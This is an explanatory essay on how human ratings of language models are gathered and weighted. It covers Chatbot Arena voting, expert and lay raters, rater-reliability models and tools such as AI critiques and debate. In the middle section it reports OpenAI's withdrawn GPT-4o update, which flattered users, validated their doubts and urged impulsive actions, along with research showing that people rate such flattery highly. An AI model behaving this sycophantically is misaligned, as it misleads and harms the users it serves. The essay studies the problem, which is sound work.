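
The five-place moves reflect how close the models' win rates were as much as careless voting. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If 10% of votes are random, a model that careful voters prefer 60% of the time wins 59%, so its lead shrinks but it stays ahead on average. With 55,000 votes, each model had about 1,700 comparisons on average, so its win rate had a margin of error of more than two percentage points. In the middle of a leaderboard, where win rates are close, that can easily amount to several places. Collecting more votes reduces this error.

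More votes wouldn't help if careless voters all used the same shortcut. Suppose careful voters are evenly split between models A and B, but 10% of all voters choose the longer answer. If A's answers are always longer, A wins 55% of the votes, however many people vote. Zhao and colleagues made their careless votes random, so their simulation doesn't cover this kind of carelessness, which is probably more common than random voting among people who at least glance at the screen.

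Platforms can't easily remove careless votes by looking for voters who disagree with the majority. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear criteria, unlimited time and an interest in the subject. They still agreed very little on reasoning, organisation, writing style and other qualities, with kappas of at most 0.27 and several below zero, so a voter who disagrees with the majority on such a question may have read both answers carefully.

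Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each user ranks whole models, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about models overall. This would require users who vote often, but most voters cast only a few votes.

Chiang and colleagues tested a method for finding users whose votes differ from the usual pattern for the models they saw. In a trial with 25 ordinary users and 25 bad ones, who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts such as "hi" a hundred times, the stricter setting caught 13 of the bad users (52%) and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. The paper reports a true positive rate of about 90%, but this is the share of flagged users who were bad, not the share of bad users caught. Someone who types sensible questions and votes for the longer answer would be even harder to catch.

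### Voters who became harder to please

Even careful voters may change their standards. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models with fixed versions, so a change in the votes on a given pair was unlikely to reflect a change in the models.

For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. It rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across all the models on the site, the share hardly changed, at 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Yet the models had improved a lot by then, and the average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average one from May 2023.

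When voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no upward or downward trend, while "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by about 14 points over the same months. The stronger model's share had fallen by several points during 2023, but relatively few people voted then, and only a few early models were available.

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise. Harder prompts could make the same models look worse, but the rise was almost as large, at 1.57 points a month, after they adjusted for language, topic, difficulty and conversation length. It also appeared within the periods between changes to the website. New voters were stricter than old ones, judging by their first recorded votes, but returning voters also became stricter, by 1.90 points a month. The researchers identified returning voters by internet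 address, so some may have been households or offices rather than individuals.

The most likely explanation is that better models raised people's expectations. Voters may also have learned to read more closely and notice more errors, which could make their votes track correctness better. Chen and colleagues can't distinguish a higher standard from closer reading. But voters didn't choose the stronger model more often in 2024, as one might have expected them to if they had become much better at finding errors.

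The steady preference for the stronger model is evidence that the votes are reliable but not that they are valid, because "stronger" here means winning more votes. A crowd that always liked longer answers would also produce a stable ranking. Chen and colleagues had no expert votes from the same period, so it is unclear whether voters moved closer to expert standards or experts' standards rose too.

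The drift matters more for labels of single answers. A developer who pools thumbs-down clicks from 2023 and 2024 may be combining two different standards, and an unchanged product can seem to be getting worse. Chen and colleagues suggest including some fixed models in every round of voting and measuring how verdicts on them change. In their data, subtracting the changes for other models reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This method removes changes that affect all the models equally, but it would not remove a constant, shared preference for length.

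### Feedback that shapes the model

A leaderboard becomes a less useful measure when developers train models to win votes on it. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta had customised a version of Llama 4 on its leaderboard "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. In the statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Arena promised to add the publicly released version and to publish more than 2,000 of the customised model's comparisons. Arena now lists only models that the public can use. This rule ensures that voters and customers get the same model, but developers can still train the public model to please voters.

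OpenAI had a more serious problem that month with feedback from its own users. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, staff who spend time with each new model before launch, said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI decided not to delay a release with good test results over a few people's impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

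The testers had noticed a change in the model's tone and style but hadn't explicitly identified it as sycophancy. Their expertise was in how ChatGPT normally behaves, not in psychological harm to users, so the episode is only weak evidence that experts catch what ordinary users miss. It does show that users can rate a model favourably on average even when experienced testers sense a fault they can't yet identify.

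User feedback may also have helped cause the sycophancy. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without the clicks, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

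How long people used the update may have mattered as much as their expertise. In its first post about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users can enjoy a compliment in one conversation but find compliments grating after a week, and many ordinary users complained soon after the release. A longer trial with the same kinds of users might have revealed the problem without any experts.

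Cheng and colleagues' experiments, published later in 2025, provide clearer evidence that people rate flattery highly, because the researchers randomly assigned who received it. Participants rated the flattering reply higher, but it left them less willing to make amends, so it did more harm than the other reply if the Reddit community was right about who was at fault.

A developer may not avoid the problem by replacing ratings with usage figures. Participants in those experiments were more willing to return to the flattering model, so a test that counted return visits could favour it too. Side-by-side comparisons might work better, since a user who sees a frank answer next to a flattering one may notice the difference. Cheng and colleagues showed each person only one kind of reply, so they couldn't test this. OpenAI collects side-by-side preferences from ChatGPT users, but it hasn't reported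 whether those favoured the withdrawn update.

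## What changes when raters are selected for expertise

Chatbot Arena and ChatGPT collect ratings from whoever is using them. Developers who pay their raters can instead hire people who know the subject. But "selected raters" can mean several things, most of which have little to do with subject knowledge.

*Screening for attention* removes raters who don't read the material. Gienapp and colleagues did this by rejecting anyone who finished a long questionnaire in under ten minutes. Screening reduces random error, and it may also make raters rely less on length or tone if they were using those to save effort. But it doesn't select for subject knowledge, and a rater who doesn't know what lisinopril does won't learn it by rereading the two ibuprofen answers.

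*Screening for agreement* keeps the candidates whose grades match those someone has already given to the same items. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard tests. Whether such a test selects for expertise depends on who gave the original grades, and in the best-known early projects AI researchers gave them.

*Recruiting by profession* means requiring raters to have a degree, a licence or work experience. It is the most direct way to get raters who can judge the content, although experts in a hurry may still be swayed by confident prose.

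*Recruiting to represent a population* means choosing raters who match, for example, a country's adults in age, sex and region. This changes whose preferences the ratings reflect but adds almost no expertise, since a representative sample of 1,000 adults would probably include only one or two pharmacists.

### Labellers who agree with the researchers

OpenAI began screening labellers closely after Ziegler and colleagues found that theirs rewarded copied sentences, which wasn't what the researchers wanted. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) responded by keeping much closer control over their labellers.

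The researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing instructions. New labellers went through paid training, where they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. The researchers kept checking agreement by drawing between 10% and 20% of each labeller's later questions from a shared pool, and they dismissed the weakest performers.

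On one set of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the labellers didn't necessarily agree with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with one another. But if the researchers count as experts, the labellers had apparently reached the level of agreement found among experts.

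The labellers' tastes seem to have changed too. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had liked summaries that simply copied from Reddit posts, but these did poorly with the new labellers. The new labellers did prefer the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, but the researchers checked and mostly agreed with them. The later project also used larger models and restricted the length of the human-written summaries, so the change in labellers may not explain all the differences between the two projects' results.

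Stiennon and colleagues tried training their reward model without labels from the workers who agreed least with the researchers, but this did not make it more accurate. Leaving out labels that workers had given with low confidence made it worse. This makes sense if the weaker workers were only noisier, because a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons averages out much of the noise and benefits from more comparisons. A bias shared by all the workers would have been hard to detect this way, since the researchers measured accuracy on labels from the same workers.

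*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers chose about 40 labellers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked models' answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and for an average mark of 6 out of 7 on the replies, but made the final choice subjectively. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging.

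None of these tests covered medicine, law or any other specialist subject. The researchers generally told labellers to skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it, but this works only when labellers recognise that they lack it. A labeller might skip a question about tensor calculus but wrongly feel able to judge one about a painkiller.

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers from the same suppliers, gave them no screening test and kept their labels out of training. These unscreened labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team, and both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. So screening didn't make the labels more consistent and hardly affected which model the labellers preferred. But the screen was mainly meant to find people who were good with sensitive content, and InstructGPT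 was so much better than GPT-3 that almost any group of raters might have noticed.

The researchers also split the screened team into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested each model on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the others with 69.6%. The labellers clearly had similar preferences, but this doesn't show whether they shared good judgement or the same biases.

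### Whose judgement the screen copies

Raters' agreement with researchers is good evidence only if the researchers' judgement is the right standard. For the Reddit summaries it was the right standard by definition, because Stiennon and colleagues aimed to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They also kept to forums that the general public could understand. AI researchers are not experts on blood pressure drugs, so agreement with them on that subject would not be good evidence that a rater had judged an answer well.

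When non-expert researchers screen raters by agreement with their own grades, they can reject the better ones. Suppose the researchers respond equally to quality and to a surface cue, so that a = b = 0.5 in the rater model R = aQ + bS + e. One candidate has the same weights, while another ignores the cue and responds more strongly to quality (a = 0.7, b = 0). The second candidate's grades correlate 0.57 with quality, compared with 0.41 for the first. But the first candidate's grades correlate 0.33 with a researcher's, compared with 0.23 for the second, so the worse rater is more likely to pass the screen. After several rounds of hiring and firing, the developer would have a team that agrees closely with the researchers but shares their bias.

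Researchers' preferences can also reach the model through the instructions. InstructGPT tended to hedge, sometimes claiming that a simple question had no single answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what a model knows. If so, the labellers were following their instructions well, and closer agreement with the researchers would have produced more hedging.

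### Raters with degrees and work experience

Developers now collect much more data from specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents 40,476 comparisons of answers from 17 language models. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science and mathematics questions, experience as a software engineer for the programming questions, and fluency in the language for the multilingual questions. The general questions, 46% of the total, had less demanding requirements.

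Three to five people rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for programming and 0.896 for the general questions. These similar values do not necessarily mean that specialists agree with one another about as well as generalists do.

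But the researchers calculated these figures after filtering the votes. They kept only the three ratings of each pair that were closest together, and discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points. This filter produces high agreement almost regardless of who is rating. If three people chose at random among the six options, their ratings would fall within two points of each other on 28% of the pairs, and the weighted kappa for those pairs would be about 0.83. The published kappas are therefore poor evidence about either group of raters.

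Filtering may also remove the cases where expertise matters most. If two raters overlook a dangerous interaction and a third gives the answer the lowest possible mark for it, the three will disagree by more than two points. The filter then discards the question-answer pair if it has only three ratings, and may drop the one rater who was right if it has five.

The company managing the raters may matter as much as their qualifications. Scale AI supplied the raters for the general, scientific and programming questions, and all three groups tended to say that one answer was clearly better. Raters from Translated, which handled the multilingual questions, more often gave cautious ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI's training may have encouraged stronger judgements, but they also say the multilingual questions may have been easier, leaving less difference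 between the answers.

Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten percentage points above the best earlier scores. Both benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better answer. Specialist labels may have contributed, but the dataset was also over four times the size of its predecessor and covered a wider range of tasks. To measure what the specialists added, someone would have to train a second reward model on lay ratings of the same answers.

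Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists even though they have the strongest models. This shows that the companies expect specialists' labels to be worth the money, but not how much better those labels are.

### A leaderboard for researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site like Chatbot Arena, but meant for scientists. A user asks a question about published research, the site finds relevant passages, two models write answers citing those same passages, and the user votes. The site had collected 20,832 votes on 47 models by January 2026.

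The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. When a second researcher from a closely related field judged the same answers, the two agreed 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. Researchers who judged the same pair again after at least two weeks gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Most of the disagreement between researchers therefore came from lasting differences in what they valued or knew rather than from carelessness.

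Votes from the wider scientific community are harder to check. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 of them and couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject, so being a researcher was evidently not enough to judge research outside their own fields. They thought 9% of the remaining votes were wrong and another 17% were debatable.

The site's voters seem less easily swayed by surface cues than the public. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues estimated the influence of these cues with the same kind of style adjustment that Chatbot Arena uses, and compared their results with those from Search Arena, a general-purpose site where models search the web before answering. A positive number means voters tended to favour the feature.

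| Effect on votes | SciArena | Search Arena | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.141 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| More citations | 0.039 | 0.209 | |
| More citations that support the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 | |
| More citations that don't support the claim | −0.154 | 0.27 | |

The most telling difference, in the last row, is how voters treated irrelevant citations. On Search Arena, these helped an answer almost as much as relevant ones, perhaps because voters counted links without opening them. SciArena's voters marked answers down for them. Between two otherwise equal models, the one with a one-unit lead in unsupportive citations would have a 57% chance of winning on Search Arena and a 46% chance on SciArena.

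But the sites differ in more than their voters. SciArena prompts models for plain text and uses another model to remove leftover formatting. All its questions concern research, where people expect to check citations, so lay readers might also be more careful there. Nobody had lay people vote on SciArena's answers, so it's unclear whether they would have ranked the models differently. The researchers who voted still somewhat favoured longer answers, either because they liked length or because the longer answers covered more.

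General leaderboards can partly select for expertise by reporting separate rankings for difficult or specialised prompts. However, these rankings filter the prompts and not the voters, and someone who asks a detailed medical question may be a patient with no medical training.

### Raters who represent a population

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of labellers who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that most comparisons had only one labeller. For legal reasons, OpenAI couldn't hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates what they felt able to judge. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers were similar. Of the 21 who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and about 85% had a university degree.

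The PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024, has a much wider range of raters, with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American populations. It concentrates on value-laden and controversial subjects. It links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so a developer can see whether a different mix of people would have favoured different answers. It records what people like, so it can't show whether a more representative group would be better at spotting a false statement.

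Recruiting a representative group doesn't guarantee a representative model. Suppose 60% of a population prefers blunt answers and 40% prefers gentle ones, and a developer recruits raters in those proportions. A standard reward model will score blunt answers about 0.4 points higher, and training will push the chatbot towards bluntness for everybody. Ouyang and colleagues accept that no single model can satisfy everyone, and suggest training models that can adapt to different groups. They also suggest giving a minority group's labels more weight when a text particularly affects that group.

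Choosing raters to represent the population is a different goal from choosing them for accuracy, and the two can conflict. If half the population believes that antibiotics cure colds, a representative panel will include people who believe it, and their votes will count. There may be no better standard than public opinion for questions about manners or politics, but there is a better one for questions about antibiotics.

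### Giving better raters more weight

Developers can also keep all their raters and give more weight to the reliable ones, provided they can tell who is reliable without an answer key. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the right answers and the raters' error rates together. For yes-or-no grades, it works roughly like this:

1. Treat the majority verdict on each answer as provisionally correct.
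2. For each rater, calculate how often they accept answers that are provisionally sound and how often they accept ones that are provisionally unsound.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is sound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If a rater accepts 90% of sound answers and 10% of unsound ones, their "yes" multiplies the odds that an answer is sound by nine. A "yes" from a rater who accepts 60% of sound answers and 50% of unsound ones multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

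Later methods extended the idea to pairwise preferences. Crowd-BT, from 2013, gives each rater a reliability c and assumes that

P(rater prefers A) = c F(s_A − s_B) + (1 − c) F(s_B − s_A)

where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley-Terry model. A rater with c = 1 follows the scores, one with c = 0.5 votes at random, and one with c = 0 votes as if the scores were reversed.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) pointed out in *The Expertise Problem* that a rater's reliability also depends on the question, since a pharmacist may be reliable on drug interactions but not on tax. They simulated four raters with different specialities, who compared a simulated figure's attempts to walk. Sending each comparison to the most expert rater instead of a random one raised the average final score from 259 to 890. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the score rose from 396 to 756, but this gain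 is less certain because results varied so much across the five runs.

The program knew how expert each simulated rater was on each question, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge wouldn't be possible with real people. Professional qualifications can serve as a rough guide to a real person's expertise. A more basic limitation is that the simulated inexpert raters vote nearly at random, whereas many real raters who don't know the answer vote for whichever response sounds confident.

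Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate raters' reliability from the votes alone. They model the probability that a rater prefers A to B as F(t(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are the items' scores and t is the rater's competence, which ranges from 1 for a good rater through 0 for a random one to −1 for one who reverses the answers. They tested the method on 250,249 judgements of which of two photographed people was older, where the true ages were known. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores put 79.01% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.21% for the new method.

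The gain may be tiny partly because the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed easy questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the methods that estimated reliability held up much better than ordinary scores. These methods are therefore useful against careless or malicious raters, but they still put about a fifth of the pairs of faces in the wrong order. One likely reason is that some people look older than they are to almost everybody, and giving some raters more weight than others won't correct an error that nearly all of them make.

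### When the majority is wrong

All these methods treat agreement between raters as evidence of reliability. When most raters make the same mistake, that evidence is misleading. Suppose nine lay raters and a pharmacist judge a series of answers about drugs, and the lay raters accept every answer that sounds confident. Dawid and Skene's method starts by treating the majority verdicts as correct. The pharmacist disagrees with many of them, so the method estimates a high error rate for her and discounts her votes.

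Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, explain why the votes can't show which side is right. Their method also multiplies the difference between two scores by the rater's trustworthiness, which can be negative. Reversing the sign of every score and of every rater's trustworthiness leaves every predicted vote the same, because the two changes cancel. The votes are therefore as consistent with the lay raters being right and the pharmacist favouring the worse option as they are with the opposite.

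The method breaks this tie in favour of the majority because it starts by assuming that all raters are equally reliable. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one who favoured the worse option, it found the right ordering every time. With one reliable rater and three who favoured the worse option, it never did. If a pharmacist were the only reliable rater, the method would classify her as consistently wrong and reverse her votes. Hosseini and colleagues state that their method needs a reliable majority.

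Lay raters are seldom that perverse, but a milder shared bias also distorts the results of these methods. Suppose an expert has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 and nine lay raters have a = b = 0.5, all with equal noise. The expert's grades correlate 0.67 with quality, compared with 0.41 for one lay rater's. But the expert's grades correlate only 0.47 with the nine lay raters' average, while a tenth lay rater's would correlate 0.52. Anyone who measured reliability by agreement with the crowd would therefore rank the expert below the lay raters.

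A small set of expert labels can prevent this. If pharmacists grade 200 of the answers first, the developer can judge raters by their agreement with the pharmacists instead of with the majority. According to Shejole and colleagues, many crowdsourcing platforms already check workers against a trusted set of answers, and Crowd-BT needs one to start from. The trusted set has to include fluent answers that are wrong, because raters who reward only fluency will pass a test in which the fluent answers are all correct.

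Even a perfect test for expertise doesn't help if none of the raters is an expert. When the developer takes a weighted average of the raters' grades, its weight on quality is the weighted average of their a's, and its weight on the cue is the weighted average of their b's. If every rater has a = b = 0.5, both averages are 0.5 however the developer distributes the weights. The developer could detect the problem using the expert labels, but would still need different raters or a direct adjustment for the cue to fix it.

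### How many lay raters an expert is worth

Experts cost more, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a few expert grades and many lay ones. The rater model gives a rough idea of how many lay grades it takes to match an expert grade. With the same weights as above, the average grade correlates with quality as follows.

| Raters per answer | Lay raters (a = b = 0.5) | Experts (a = 0.9, b = 0.1) |
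|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 17 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.99 |

It takes seventeen lay raters together to match one expert. No number of them can match two experts, because the lay raters' correlation can never exceed 0.71.

One expert costs as much as seven lay raters at the top rate that the data supplier Mercor reportedly offered psychiatry experts, assuming everyone works at the same speed. Seven lay raters reach 0.62 and the expert reaches 0.67, so the expert is better value. The difference is small, and a developer who needed only a rough ranking might reasonably prefer lay raters if experts were hard to find.

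The choice matters more in training. Suppose a developer again keeps the best-rated of a model's 16 answers. A panel of 17 lay raters and a single expert would each raise quality by about 1.18 standard deviations, but the panel would also raise the surface cue by 1.18, compared with only 0.13 for the expert. Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different models, one much wordier or more confident in tone than the other.

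These results depend heavily on the weight lay raters give the cue. If that weight were 0.2 instead of 0.5, four lay raters would match one expert and nine would match two, and at Mercor's rates the lay raters would be cheaper. The expert's weight of 0.1 is also an assumption, and the experiments that changed an answer's length or tone mostly did not include experts. Before paying for thousands of specialist labels, a developer could measure both weights by having each group rate plain and polished versions of a few hundred answers.

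## Whether time, tools and AI assistance narrow the gap

A developer who can't afford specialists can give lay raters more time, a search engine, a list of criteria or help from another model. How much these changes help depends on whether the raters are merely hurried or lack knowledge they can't pick up during the task.

### Time and sources

People can't learn much about a hard scientific question in half an hour. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had specialists write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry for *GPQA*. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant subject answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could use the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

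These people were answering questions, not grading answers. Grading could be easier than answering, because a written answer gives the reader steps to check, or harder, because a wrong answer may come with a convincing argument. The questions were also designed to be "Google-proof", unlike most questions people ask a chatbot.

Sources help much more with facts that anyone can understand once they find them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. The claims, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune, came from a dataset of statements written from Wikipedia to fool people. People who saw only the claim, with no time limit, were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search tool were right 73% of the time. Some of their remaining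 errors arose because the passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims.

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) argues that lay raters can't be relied on to understand evidence documents or judge their relevance, and it used experts in seven fields instead. The Wikipedia experiment doesn't refute this, because a lay person can count Neptune's moons in an encyclopaedia article but may not know whether the results of an ibuprofen trial in healthy adults apply to people who take lisinopril.

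### Criteria from experts

A *rubric*, or list of grading criteria, might give non-experts some of an expert's knowledge. In *Almost an Expert*, experts and novices wrote feedback on a visual design, with or without an expert's rubric. Feedback from novices who had the rubric was rated as valuable as the experts' feedback. This is the cleanest test of the idea because it varied expertise and the rubric separately, but it measured how valuable the feedback seemed, not whether a grade was right.

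The evidence on grades is patchier. In *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A* (2018), crowdworkers rated 273 answers from Brainly, a site where students help one another. Workers without criteria gave higher ratings on average than workers with them. When workers had several criteria, their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the researchers' ratings on a sample of 50 answers. The researchers rated that sample only with the criteria, so it's unclear whether the criteria brought the workers' ratings closer to the researchers' or just made the workers stricter.

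Poor criteria can leave raters close to guessing. In an experiment for *RubricBench* (2026), people choosing between two answers were right 92.0% of the time with human-written criteria and 61.0% of the time with criteria written by Gemini. Nobody in this comparison worked without criteria, so it doesn't show how much the human-written ones helped.

Even people who know the subject can apply the same criteria differently. *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric* (2017) describes how teaching assistants used a rubric to grade two solutions to a physics problem, one detailed and one brief. They mostly agreed with expert graders about how well each solution described the problem, but they applied the "explication" category differently, and their overall scores didn't match the experts'. Since these graders had a rubric and a background in physics, the disagreement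 probably came from how they read the criteria.

The evidence from translation is more encouraging. In Freitag and colleagues' study, the professionals who ranked systems differently from crowdworkers had also been asked to mark individual errors. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler version of error marking, in which raters highlight each error, rate its severity and then score the translation. They don't have to classify the errors, which is the part that requires experts. On English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human, this method was cheaper than the experts' scheme and its results were as good. Some of the earlier gap may therefore have come from the task rather than from training. But a rater who isn't an expert in classifying errors may still be a trained translator, so this doesn't show that any bilingual crowdworker would be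 good enough.

An answer key may help more than a long list of criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), AI judges graded answers with either a full rubric or only the official answer. On five questions where the answers differed in quality, reliability was almost identical, with an intraclass correlation of 0.880 for the full rubric and 0.888 for the official answer alone. People might behave differently from AI judges, but if the result carries over, a developer could pay a pharmacist to answer the ibuprofen question once and then have lay raters compare many models' answers with it. That wouldn't work for essays, which have no official answer.

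### An assistant that checks facts

Another group in Si and colleagues' experiment read an explanation from ChatGPT instead of the Wikipedia passages. ChatGPT was given the passages, and its explanations included a verdict on whether the claim was true. These verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims, which made ChatGPT more accurate than unaided crowdworkers.

| What people saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong | Minutes per claim |
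|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

ChatGPT's explanations saved readers a minute and a half per claim without lowering overall accuracy. But when an explanation was wrong, its readers did worse than people without help, who judged 49% of those claims correctly. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many said that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the topic.

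Raters are about equally accurate with either kind of help (73% and 74%), but explanations create a shared bias, because everyone who reads the same wrong explanation tends to make the same mistake. If five people judged each claim and the majority decided, the rates in the table imply that panels would be right about 86% of the time with passages and 82% with explanations. This assumes that their errors are otherwise independent and that the claims within each column are equally hard. Under the same assumptions, a very large panel reading explanations would only match ChatGPT's own accuracy of 78%.

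Si and colleagues also showed people one explanation of why a claim was true and another of why it was false. This made people less likely to agree with ChatGPT when it was wrong, but they were no more accurate than people who read the passages. Showing passages and an explanation together didn't improve accuracy over passages alone either.

In a larger study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters from Prolific decided whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. The raters could search the web, and they were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, judged against labels from a separate group of carefully chosen raters. An AI fact-checker that also searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

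The researchers then looked at the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. The AI judged 60.5% of them correctly, while the raters' majority verdict was correct on 71.3%, so a developer might expect the AI's help to make raters less accurate on these sentences.

New groups of raters judged these sentences while seeing different parts of the AI's work. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

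Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict correctly judged 86% of the sentences the AI had got right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the rest. Raters who saw only the evidence improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong. The eight-point gain is approximate because the unaided scores for the two kinds of sentence don't quite average to the overall 69.3%. An AI that is a weaker judge can apparently still help raters by supplying evidence, as long as they don't see its reasoning and verdict.

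The four-point gain was modest and didn't last. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence from the AI no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than having no help. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise in unaided accuracy to practice, though better raters may also have been more likely to come back. In either case, a large part of the original shortfall wasn't permanent.

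Their best result came from accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise using a majority vote of raters. This gave 89.3% accuracy with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence, and both were more accurate than the AI alone. But the unaided votes came from the first round and the aided votes from a later round that earlier participants could join, so practice may account for some of the two-point difference here too.

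### Written critiques

An assistant can also point out an answer's faults and leave the rater to decide whether they matter. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked labellers at OpenAI to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. In one case, the critique was that the summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom when the story was set in the video game Minecraft.

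Labellers found about 50% more flaws when they had a model's critiques. Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily make grades more accurate, since an assistant that criticises every answer won't help anyone tell good answers from bad. In a second test, which partly addresses this problem, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw in each. Labellers with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

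The researchers trained one model both to write the work being graded and to critique it, so the critic had no more knowledge than the writer. The labellers could also read the original text, so a critique mainly helped them see where to look. That should help a rater who lacks time more than one who lacks knowledge. The researchers didn't compare the labellers' grades with an expert's.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI critics found more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found errors in hundreds of answers labelled "flawless" in OpenAI's training data. Most of those answers were for tasks that didn't involve code.

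But the critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. A rater who believes such a report will reject a good program, so critiques can reduce the number of missed bugs while increasing the number of good programs rejected. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The contractors helped by filtering the critic's claims, which would be much harder for someone who couldn't read code.

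### Debate before a lay judge

In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Exposing the other's mistakes helps a debater win, so the judge may be able to find the right answer without knowing the subject. If the question were about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, one debater could quote a warning from a drug reference, and the other would have to argue that it doesn't apply.

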